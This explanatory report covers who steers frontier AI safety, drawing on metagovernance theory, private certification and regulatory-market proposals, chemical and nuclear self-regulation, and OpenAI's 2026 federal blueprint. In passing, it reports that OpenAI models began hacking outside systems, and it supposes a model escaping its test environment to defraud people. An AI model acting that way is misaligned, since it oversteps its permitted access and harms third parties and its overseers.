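# Who steers frontier AI safety when no single authority is in charge

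## The organisations involved and what it means to steer without commanding

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. The main worries include models that help with biological or cyber attacks and models that act against their operators' intentions. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and do much of the safety work on them. Government institutes test some of the models, mostly by agreement with the companies. Outside evaluators also test models or examine a company's safety practices, which requires the company's permission.

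None of these organisations commands the others. Suppose an institute tests a model before release and gets past its safeguards, and an outside evaluator then does the same. The company can read both reports and still release the model on the planned date. Depending on the country and the model, the testers may have no power to stop it. Yet companies let testers in, sign pledges and publish safety rules for themselves, and several did so before any law required it. Scholars of public administration call this kind of influence metagovernance, which means steering a network of self-governing organisations by shaping its aims, membership, rules and resources instead of giving orders.

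### What each group controls and what it needs

Companies control the models, deciding when to train them, when to sell them, and who may examine them first and for how long. They also hold the internal records that would show how they made these decisions. Many of the leading companies have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards or limits that follow. But companies lack credibility, because people have little reason to trust a seller's assurance about its own product until someone without a stake has checked it. Companies also lack expertise in some fields, since governments do not freely share some of what they know about weapons and hostile states with software firms.

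Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre now called CAISI test advanced AI models. They can offer a company the credibility of government testing, knowledge from the security services, and a channel to the officials who might one day regulate it. In return, they need access to the model, preferably before release and with fewer restrictions than customers have. They also have to hire people whom the companies can pay far more.

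Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, are part of neither the companies nor government. They have methods for measuring what a model can do and a reputation for independence, but they need funding and access to models.

Companies and evaluators depend on each other unequally. A company that falls out with an evaluator has to explain why, but the evaluator may have no unreleased model left to test. Theorists of governance expect this imbalance. In *Governance and Metagovernance*, the sociologist Bob Jessop (2002) defines governance as self-organisation among independent actors who depend on one another in complicated ways, and he adds that these actors are highly unlikely to have equal power, almost whatever they are trying to govern.

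### Metagovernance, heterarchy and governance networks

The starting point is an argument that the Dutch scholar Jan Kooiman made in the early 1990s. As Torfing and Sørensen (2014) report in *The European Debate on Governance by Networks*, he argued that complex and changing problems demand more knowledge and capacity than any single organisation has, state or non-state. If that is right, groups of organisations must do the work, and somebody has to look after the conditions under which they operate. Kooiman called this task the "governance of governance".

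In *The Rise of Governance and the Risks of Failure*, Jessop calls this kind of arrangement a heterarchy, meaning that no organisation ranks above all the others, or that the ranking changes with the question. The members run their own affairs, so no single chain of command can coordinate them. They also depend on one another, so coordination works badly when each simply reacts to the others after the event, as firms in a market do. AI testing has both properties, and its ranking changes with the question. The company ranks first when the question is whether a model goes on sale, but the government does when it is whether a test may draw on classified material about pathogens.

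Jessop describes metagovernance as the "organization of self-organization" and cautions against confusing it with a higher tier of government to which everyone else answers. A metagovernor designs institutions and promotes shared visions, while the other organisations still make their own decisions. In his account, the state is at best first among equals, though it keeps some special duties. It sets ground rules, hears appeals, strengthens weaker parties, and takes responsibility as a last resort when other arrangements fail.

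That list includes the "relative monopoly of organizational intelligence" that Jessop says governments have and use to shape what everyone else expects. This fits frontier AI badly because the companies know the most about frontier models, and a government learns much of what it knows from what they agree to show it.

*Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks* (Sørensen and Torfing, 2017) defines a governance network as a horizontal arrangement of "interdependent but operationally autonomous actors" who collaborate to create public value through regulated self-regulation. Frontier AI safety may not fully meet this definition. The organisations involved are autonomous and depend on one another, but a shared effort to create public value describes an institute better than a company trying to launch a product. A looser definition fits better, in which a governance network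 is a group of independent organisations that depend on one another and jointly regulate a matter of public concern.

Metagovernance overlaps with two other ideas, but neither replaces it. Orchestration is pursuing a goal by supporting and persuading willing intermediaries. Polycentric governance is governance by several partly independent centres, with none in overall charge.

Klijn and Koppenjan (2012), in *Governance Network Theory*, judged that metagovernance had so far been mostly a "verbal innovation". They also worried that some versions of it bring back hierarchical control in a more opaque and manipulative form. The same concern applies to AI, because a government that steers through confidential testing agreements has influence that outsiders cannot easily inspect or contest.

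### The four tools

Sørensen and Torfing sort the means of metagovernance into four categories. With two of them the metagovernor sets conditions and then stands back:

- Institutional design creates the arena, decides who is in it and sets the basic rules of engagement. A government does this when it founds a testing institute and settles with companies at what stage the institute will see a model.
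- Framing defines the network's task, supplies a story about why it matters, and backs preferred strategies with money or privileges. Public grants for research on measuring biological risk are an example, and so is a shared pledge such as the September accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

The other two are hands-on:

- Facilitation lowers the cost of working together, mediates conflicts and helps the members learn from one another. An institute does this when it brings company and outside testers together to agree on how to run and report the same test.
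- Participation means joining in the work and trying to influence the result from inside, as when an institute's staff test an unreleased model alongside the company's own team.

The four tools complement one another, but it is difficult to judge how forcefully to use them. Sørensen and Torfing argue that members lose their motivation to take part when a metagovernor controls them too tightly, and that the network drifts away from public goals when control is too loose. Voluntary AI testing has this problem. Companies may stop volunteering their models if an institute demands a say over the launch date, but an institute that asks for very little will keep its access without gaining any influence.

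To explain who is in a position to use these tools, Sørensen and Torfing borrow a list of four resources from the political scientist Christopher Hood, with the initials NATO. Nodality is a central position with many contacts, authority is either formal power or the respect of others in the network, treasure is money, and organisation is the staff and skill to support the network. Public bodies usually have all four, and private ones sometimes have one or more. The balance is different in frontier AI, where governments keep the formal authority but companies have money and technical staff on a scale that a testing institute cannot match. The companies also have a good deal of nodality, because every test of an unreleased model goes through its developer.

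Private organisations can also act as metagovernors, and several metagovernors may compete. A company that chooses which evaluators get access, and on what terms, is designing part of the network that checks it.

The theory may not carry over fully to frontier AI, because it comes largely from work on public services and regional development. Sørensen and Torfing illustrate their argument with elderly care in Denmark, where public authorities run or fund much of the care. Frontier AI companies do not depend on a municipality's budget. The evidence that network management works is also fairly weak. Klijn and Koppenjan cite a survey of people involved in spatial planning projects, in which networks with more intensive management performed better, but the survey measured performance by the respondents' own perceptions.

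### The shadow of hierarchy

Organisations that regulate themselves usually do so in a country with a legislature. *Games Real Actors Could Play* (Scharpf, 1994) analysed negotiations that take place inside an existing structure, whether a hierarchical organisation or a self-organising network. Jessop takes from it the phrase "in the shadow of hierarchy", which means that the parties bargain freely but all know that an authority could impose an outcome.

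Héritier and Lehmkuhl define the phrase more exactly in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*. Legislators threaten to pass an unwelcome law unless the affected firms change their behaviour, or they offer inducements. Firms respond according to how likely they think the law is and what form it would take. Suppose a voluntary measure would cost a company *C*, a law would cost it *L*, and the measure would lower the chance of that law by *p*. Considering the threat alone, the measure is worthwhile when *C* is less than *p* × *L*. A remote threat therefore secures only low-cost concessions, and even under a serious threat a company has reason to offer the cheapest measure that will satisfy the legislators. The calculation also changes if the threat recedes after the company has made its promise.

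The same paper distinguishes forms of self-regulation by how much the government is involved. Under plain self-regulation, private actors make the rules without political intervention. Under regulated self-regulation, they make the rules within a framework that legislation sets, and under co-regulation, public and private actors write the rules jointly. A frontier safety framework that a company writes voluntarily is plain self-regulation. If a statute requires the company to have one but lets it decide the contents, the same document becomes regulated self-regulation.

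There is evidence from older industries that the shadow of hierarchy matters. In one study that Héritier and Lehmkuhl introduce, the threat of legislation prompted firms in the European paper and PVC industries to regulate themselves. The firms still needed at least a weak shadow of hierarchy to carry out what they had agreed, because monitoring by campaign groups was not enough by itself. Héritier and Lehmkuhl also draw on the theory of delegation to hypothesise that the more technologically complex a field is, the less control a government has over those it leaves to govern themselves. If that holds for AI, legislators will struggle to make a threat specific enough for companies to take it seriously.

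### Which form of network fits

In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis distinguish three ways of running a network. The members can run it together, on more or less equal terms. One member can act as lead organisation and coordinate the main activities and decisions, as a hospital may do in community health. The third way is for the members or a government to set up a separate administrative body whose only job is to run the network. Which form is likely to work depends on four conditions.

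| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills and coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by its members | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate administrative body | Moderate, with members monitoring the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

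Frontier AI safety seems poorly suited to being governed jointly by its member organisations. Provan and Kenis expect that form to work best with fewer than six to eight organisations, and the companies, institutes and evaluators together exceed that number. The companies compete for customers and staff, which makes widespread trust hard to build. Everyone agrees that catastrophes are bad, but they disagree about how much delay or expense a given risk justifies, which they would need to agree on to make release decisions together. Testing also requires skills and access that no single group has.

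The last of these conditions points towards a separate administrative body. But its members need moderately high agreement on goals and enough trust in the body to let it coordinate them. An industry association would be unsuitable because it would represent the companies and leave out the organisations that check them.

The remaining form, the lead organisation, is the closest fit, but an awkward one. Provan and Kenis observe that it rests on two-sided ties between the leader and each of the other members. Frontier AI has plenty of these, such as a company's agreement with one institute or its contract with one evaluator, but the organisation in the middle is usually the company. A government institute has the legitimacy to lead but does not control access to the models. The result is more like several small networks, each with a developer at its hub, than a single network led by a public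 body.

The organisations involved in frontier AI safety may not form a network in the strict sense. Provan and Kenis use the word only for three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own, and a set of bilateral agreements does not meet that definition.

### Information, debate and consequences

A metagovernor can steer a network skilfully even if nobody in it has to answer for the outcome. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* provides the standard test of whether anyone does. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

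This gives three stages. At the information stage, the actor tells the forum what it did and, particularly after a failure, why. At the debate stage, the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. The forum then passes judgement, and consequences may follow, either formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as damaging publicity. Bovens requires only the possibility of consequences, since a forum may well approve of what it hears.

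The definition includes informal and even self-imposed obligations, so a voluntary audit can qualify. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and recommend changes, but they can't enforce those changes and rely on parliament to apply pressure. An AI evaluator with no power over a launch could work the same way if someone with that power acted on its findings.

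Bovens excludes two things that often pass for accountability. Transparency alone is insufficient because publishing a document does not oblige any forum to examine it. He also excludes consultation, because it informs decisions before an organisation makes them, while accountability concerns what the organisation has already done. A company that publishes a long safety report on launch day has therefore supplied information, but it is accountable only if a forum can question it about the report and a consequence could follow. An accountability gap is a point at which nobody must explain a decision, nobody is entitled to judge it, or no consequence can follow.

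Closing such gaps can make cooperation harder, which Jessop describes as a dilemma between accountability and efficiency. Shared work makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision, but drawing clear lines of responsibility can get in the way of that work. For example, a company may show an evaluator less if it knows that the evaluator reports to a regulator.

### Why metagovernance fails too

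Jessop thinks that replacing failing markets and clumsy governments with networks, and then managing those networks better when they fail, won't put an end to failure. Markets fail by allocating resources inefficiently, states by missing their goals, and networks by turning into a "talking shop". Metagovernance is likely to fail as well, since it is one more attempt at coordination.

Some of his reasons apply directly to AI. Whoever steers has to rely on a simplified picture of the system, which may be wrong about cause and effect. A test that misses a dangerous capability would mislead everybody who relied on it, however well they cooperated. Representatives can lose touch with the people they speak for. Members who have to trust one another also compete, so short-term self-interest can weaken an agreement they all wanted.

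A network's success also has no fixed measure, because the members revise their goals as they negotiate. A company that rewrites its safety framework may have learned something or may be backing out of a promise, and readers cannot tell which from the new text alone. Jessop later restated the point for metagovernance, arguing that no one is in a position to identify the conditions for its success unambiguously and without dispute.

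He advises keeping a varied set of tools, so that another is available when one stops working, and carrying on as if success were possible while expecting to fall short. He calls this attitude irony and contrasts it with that of the cynic, who sets out to create the appearance of success and offers "words that work but policies that fail".

The claim that everything fails is too general to be much use by itself, since it fits any outcome. Jessop concedes that degrees of failure still matter, and an assessment of steering has to measure those degrees.

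### Judging whether a tool works

A steering tool is any means by which one organisation tries to change another's behaviour, such as a pledge, a test, an audit, funding, publicity or a threat of law. Provan and Kenis call a network effective when it achieves good results that its members could not normally have achieved alone, and they let whoever is judging decide which results count. This standard is too permissive for frontier AI, because companies, institutes and evaluators all have reasons to praise arrangements they helped to build.

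A stricter test is whether anyone can trace a change to the tool. A tool is effective if it had a traceable effect on a decision about developing, releasing or securing a model, such as a postponed launch, an extra safeguard before release, or tighter protection for the files that contain the model. It is partial if the traceable effect reached only disclosure or procedure, so that the company published more or added a step to its review but made the same decisions about its models. It is nominal if it had neither kind of effect.

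Tracing a change to an outside organisation takes more than a sequence of events. If a company fixes a flaw a week after an institute reports it, the company's own staff may already have found it. The case is stronger when there is a record of what the company intended before the test, when the tester and the company separately describe the same change, or when the company admits something it had reason to keep quiet. "Effective" here means only that the organisation changed what the company did, so a postponed launch counts even if the delay was unwise or made nobody safer.

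Much of the record is secret for commercial or security reasons, so "unknown" must be an allowed verdict. It differs from "nominal", which requires seeing enough of a company's decisions to say that they went ahead unchanged. The threat of law is especially hard to grade because, when it works, no law is passed and the company acts voluntarily, as it might have done anyway. Confidential testing is hard to grade for a similar reason. If an institute reports privately and the launch goes ahead on time, an outsider cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored it.

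## The case for letting companies police themselves

People ranging from White House officials to libertarian policy analysts think companies should steer frontier AI safety themselves, but they disagree about how much checking self-regulation needs. Some would rely on the companies' promises, while others want private inspectors, licensed by a government, to examine each company. They mostly agree on why a government agency that wrote detailed rules would do the job badly.

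### Why companies might do it better

The case starts from the claim that AI companies know more about safety than governments do. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describe a "technical deficit" in government. They point out that legislators can demand that an AI system be unbiased or robust, but nobody has yet turned those words into working standards. Companies developed much of the existing practice themselves, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball adds that regulators who know much less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them. A government agency might then enforce the companies' own opinions more slowly than the companies would.

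Even if the companies know the most, they may still not know enough. Ball himself writes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them.

Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. Some laws and proposals apply only to models above a certain threshold, and Ball notes that many of these thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra late-stage training. Companies also adjust their models almost weekly, so the model a rule covers keeps changing. China is a partial counterexample, because Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. A government can evidently write precise rules quickly, though Hadfield and Clark add that nobody knows how this standard affects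 the quality and cost of the models.

A company may also follow rules more willingly if it wrote them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) long held a similar view, and avoided supervising the management of power plants because it thought intrusive oversight would destroy the operators' sense of ownership for safety. It abandoned this approach only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a series of mishaps at other plants.

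The remaining arguments are about government itself. Ball thinks a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Doctors, lawyers and media companies could all push for rules that make AI less useful, such as requiring a licensed professional to review its output. He also doubts that Congress would fund the regulator's work, since it has underfunded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support those controls. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

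### Meta-regulation

Most serious arguments for self-regulation keep some role for the state. Under meta-regulation, the state supervises how a company regulates itself but leaves the detailed rules to the company. A law might require a developer to assess the dangers of its models and write a plan for managing them. An agency or a private certifier may have to approve the plan. The state then checks whether the company follows the plan and whether the plan works, and both sides revise their requirements as they learn. Hadfield and Clark treat this continual learning as the defining feature of meta-regulation.

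Meta-regulation is narrower than metagovernance, which steers a whole network and often has no legal basis. It is close to what Héritier and Lehmkuhl call regulated self-regulation. Its weakness is that the supervisor must be able to tell whether a plan is good or only well written, which takes some of the knowledge that governments supposedly lack.

### Self-policing by promise

The form of self-policing that the White House presented in September 2026 involves very little supervision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the September accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The document calls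 for outside evaluators and board oversight. It also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so some threat of government intervention remains.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, it weakens the argument from knowledge, because people inside the company knew about the problem and their knowledge did not determine what happened.

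The Cato Institute gave qualified support to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary document released by the White House and some of the leading AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. His other posts that month discuss the lack of limits on government sanctions and the growth of differing state laws, neither of which a voluntary commitment can settle. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) wants a single federal statute to override the state laws. So even a sympathetic critic of regulation thinks some legislation is necessary, partly to protect the companies.

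Others doubt that the September accord amounts to self-regulation at all. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, had already argued in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) that a company does not join a system of self-regulation just by agreeing to let someone look at its model. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

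### Ball's proposal: certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball's scheme gives companies a reason to accept inspection. It would work as follows.

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private standards bodies. At federal level its members would include the heads of agencies with AI expertise and people whom Congress and the President appoint. The commission would judge whether an applicant is technically competent and independent of the industry, but would have no broad power to make rules.
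2. Each licensed body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. An AI developer chooses whether to join, and if so which body to join. The body certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses that protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
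5. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and renews their licences. It can revoke the licence of any body that acts negligently, for example by ignoring violations.

The protection would not cover a developer's own conduct, so people could still sue if a model escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded them. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

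Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. One might specialise in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and another in start-ups that build AI agents. They would also compete with ordinary law, because a developer that disliked all of them could stay out and defend any lawsuits in court.

Whether developers would join depends on those chances. Leaving reputation aside, joining pays if meeting the standards and paying for audits costs a company less each year than it expects to lose in lawsuits over misuse. But those losses are hard to estimate because the courts have not settled how far developers are liable for what their customers do. If judges turned out to be lenient, developers would gain less from joining and the scheme would have little influence over them.

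The reward shifts risk to the public. If a customer used a certified model to harm someone, the victim usually could not sue the developer, however large the loss. Ball argues that the law already treats basic technologies this way, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. He is open to a weaker version that fully protects developers only below some level of damage, such as $500 million. The choice matters a good deal for frontier safety because the disasters that people worry about most could easily exceed that amount.

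### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark, who first set out their idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They share his hope that competing private firms will invent better methods of inspection, but they give government a larger role. Under their model, companies must buy the services of a licensed private regulator. The government sets the results regulators must achieve, and each regulator works out how to achieve them. A company can choose and switch regulators, and its regulator may have the power to fine it.

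They sketch how this could work for biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would set the licence condition, at first in general terms: the company's testing must justify high confidence that a model doesn't help non-state groups make certain toxins. The group would keep checking the licensed companies and tighten the condition as knowledge improved. One private regulator could hold licences in several countries, which would spare developers a separate inspection in each.

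The reason for leaving goals to government is what Hadfield and Clark call the "democratic deficit" of the private standards bodies that many governments now turn to for technical detail. Mueller (2026) defends those bodies, arguing that voluntary standards from an open process are the most promising "second-best" where ideal governance is out of reach. Hadfield and Clark reply with an example from 1836, when the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers. Engineers could settle those standards among themselves because everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode. Standards for AI, however, often involve choices on which people reasonably disagree, such as what counts as discrimination. Most of the experts on the committees of the main international standards body also work for companies that will adopt the standards.

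This objection is weaker for the gravest risks, since hardly anyone wants AI to help build a biological weapon. But it still applies when someone has to decide how much delay to accept for a small reduction in that risk.

In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) urges caution about an AI version of FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He would reserve new governance for clear market failures, or for cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development.

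### What happened in the chemical industry

Neither Ball's scheme nor a regulatory market exists for frontier AI, but other industries have tried to police themselves. The best-known test of self-policing concerns Responsible Care, a program the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in 1989. Public opinion of the chemical industry had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

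Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but let each firm set its own targets. King and Lenox observe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the result. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

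King and Lenox used the US government's register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each release by the toxicity of the chemical. Then, for each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a facility with a given number of employees would normally emit:

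predicted emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

The gap between a facility's actual and predicted emissions measured how dirty it was for its type. The study averaged these gaps across each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox treat this second result cautiously because it lost statistical significance once they controlled for permanent differences between firms. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Membership did not speed up improvement in either analysis. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could point to real progress that the programme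 may have done nothing to cause.

The study measured emissions but not accidents or injuries, on which the programme may have done better. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would make them look dirtier.

King and Lenox think opportunism was stronger than the influences that supporters of self-regulation had counted on. Those supporters had expected members to shame laggards, absorb new values and copy one another's best methods. But poor performers can join to hide among better firms, and any member can adopt the codes on paper without doing the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since every firm benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it helped earn it. King and Lenox also point out that members were protecting their reputation,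 which a trade association can do by working on public perception instead of pollution.

Antitrust law makes it harder for an association to punish its members, because competitors who jointly penalise a firm may be breaking the law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from joint safety testing and information sharing.

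Responsible Care later became stricter, adding mandatory compliance and auditing, as Basta notes in the trade press. The injury rate for members' employees was 0.64 in 2023, down from 0.74 a year earlier, with no deaths, according to the industry's own figures, reported by 3E. Those figures don't compare members with non-members, so they can't show what the stricter programme achieved.

### Why nuclear operators did better

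Defenders of self-regulation usually cite the nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety and credits self-regulation for this surprising success.

King and Lenox, who discuss Rees's work, list several ways nuclear power differed from the chemical industry. It had far fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had an agency with real power in the background, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

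The operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, explains that they in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents, so one badly run plant could cost them all money. INPO membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant outside it would have found insurance nearly impossible to get. INPO also used experienced plant operators as inspectors, who knew where to look for problems.

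In the 1990s, the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Rees studied the operators' own inspections, so this doesn't refute his argument, but it suggests that the threat of enforcement can matter even when the enforcing agency leaves a lot unchecked.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, and a disaster at one of them would probably hurt the rest. But it lacks the other conditions. The companies compete hard, they do not insure one another, and no one can shut down a signatory's operations under the September accord. An accord that depends on moral obligation is closer to the early Responsible Care, and the evidence from the chemical industry gives little reason to expect much from it. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders",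 who could be a regulator or independent certifiers. Ball's private bodies and Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would both qualify.

### Would private regulators compete by being lenient?

Under both proposals, a company might choose the least demanding inspector, which would give inspectors who depend on fees a reason to demand less.

Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because the government sets the quality. A regulator that failed to deliver the required results would lose its licence. They say this threat has to be realistic, so there must be enough regulators for companies to switch easily if one closes. They suggest that governments might cap each regulator's share of the market.

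This argument is persuasive where results are easy to count. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars to see which regulator's clients crash more often. It cannot do the same for catastrophes that have never happened, so the biological weapons example relies on an expert group's judgement about "high confidence" instead of a measurable result. The market may also be too small. Only six companies signed the September accord, and it is unclear how many competing regulators so few customers could support.

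Ball relies on collective punishment. When the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would avoid a lax body, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. This recreates some of the mutual dependence that Devanney describes among nuclear operators. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and intends the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

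The bluntness of revocation could also protect a lax body. If most leading developers had joined it, revoking its licence would strip them all of protection at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that. And in Ball's own example, the commission acts after a model has caused major harm. Until then, the lenient body is the cheaper choice for developers, unless the commission's routine audits catch its laxity.

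Those audits require public officials who can recognise poor testing. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would have to build the expertise to evaluate private regulators. That should be easier than writing technical rules for every new model, but it means that private regulation still depends on expertise within government, and the lack of that expertise was the first argument for private regulation.

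## The case for shared steering, with or without a government at its centre

Some writers conclude that companies, inspectors and governments will have to share the steering because they all depend on one another. These writers disagree about whether a coordinator is needed. Some want a government to bring the others together, support the ones it trusts and get them to agree on who does what. Others prefer several independent checks, each with its own leverage over the companies, and see no reason to wait for a coordinator.

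### Orchestration

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) sets out orchestration, the theory behind convening. An orchestrator that cannot reach its goal alone looks for an intermediary that already shares the goal and offers it support. The intermediary then tries to change the behaviour of a third party, the target. In frontier AI, the orchestrator could be a government testing institute, the intermediary an evaluator such as METR, and the target a developer.

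The support can be material, such as money or equipment, or it can be guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, which give the intermediary more standing with the target. The orchestrator can attach conditions to its support, but it cannot give the intermediary orders. *Orchestration* (2015), by the same scholars, calls the method indirect and soft. An institute is orchestrating if it funds an outside evaluator to test a company's model, but not if it runs the tests itself under a voluntary agreement, because it is then dealing with the company directly.

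Abbott and colleagues contrast orchestration with delegation, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and can take it back. A principal can hire for ability and use its control to keep the agent in line, so its main worry is an agent that is capable but unwilling. An orchestrator has to choose intermediaries for their goals, and may end up with one that is willing but incapable. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation supported multi-ethnic local groups. The groups shared the donors' aim, but people on all sides of the conflict despised them for staying neutral, and they achieved little politically. An AI evaluator can be just as committed and still lack the access or computing power to test a model properly.

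Governments tend to orchestrate when they have weak enforcement powers or when opponents could block a formal grant of authority. They may also have to orchestrate if few third parties can do the job. For example, governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, despite delays and overspending, because switching suppliers is costly and embarrassing. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so a formal contract between a government and an evaluator would probably work much like orchestration too.

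Orchestration tends to fail when the intermediary would have to risk heavy losses. The rulers of Renaissance Italy could not make their hired commanders fight battles that threatened the commanders' lives and livelihoods. An evaluator that depends on access to models takes a similar but smaller risk if it publicly opposes a launch. Support can also make an intermediary less loyal. European governments helped their national banks grow after 1992, and many of the largest later lobbied for European rather than national supervision.

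Abbott and colleagues accept that orchestration can become "whitewashing", in which governments pretend to govern. They argue that where delegation is impossible, orchestration should be compared with having no governance at all. This test is much easier to pass than showing that a tool changed a decision about a model.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

A convener also needs something for the others to agree on. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, divides the task into three parts in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*. Standards are a detailed, shared account of what counts as safe and secure enough. Incentives give the leading developers a reason to meet the standards, and evidence lets competitors, governments and the public believe that the developers have met them.

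The evidence can come from what a company publishes or from outside assessment, which ranges from testing the public product to auditing training data and internal documents. Protecting whistleblowers can also provide evidence, because if employees can safely report a serious violation and nobody does, outsiders have some reason to think no flagrant violation has occurred.

Brundage would like a US federal law that fines companies for breaking specific standards and rewards them for reporting their mistakes honestly. Such a law would go well beyond orchestration. But he also wants several independent sources of pressure, or "demand signals", including insurers, investors and corporate customers. An interest group would find it harder to capture all of them than just one, and a company that cares little about insurance premiums may still fear lawsuits. He notes that people can accept his three-part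 scheme and still disagree about whether governments or private organisations should supply the incentives.

### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is a detailed plan for putting a government at the centre of frontier AI safety. It proposes that Congress turn the common elements of frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois into national law, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

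CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding and legal powers. Once it had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release:

1. CAISI tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, and recommends changes.
2. The developer decides whether to release the model. CAISI cannot stop it.
3. The developer publishes the findings and explains how it responded.
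4. If CAISI misses a deadline set by law, the developer can release the model without penalty.

The blueprint also includes orchestration. CAISI would certify outside assessors and give them grants. The assessors would examine developers' security, internal use of models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. These assessments would no longer be voluntary for developers above a certain capability level.

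Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, marked up the plan line by line in a document also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She argues that the plan's obligations form a sequence, and that many of the early steps are missing.

| What OpenAI proposes | What Khan says it depends on |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of severe risks | Accepted ways to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement |
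| Annual independent audits | Common audit standards and enough qualified auditors |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | A definition of such an incident |
| Liability for severe harms | A standard of care, and rules on who can sue |
| Federal law that overrides state laws | A federal system that already works |

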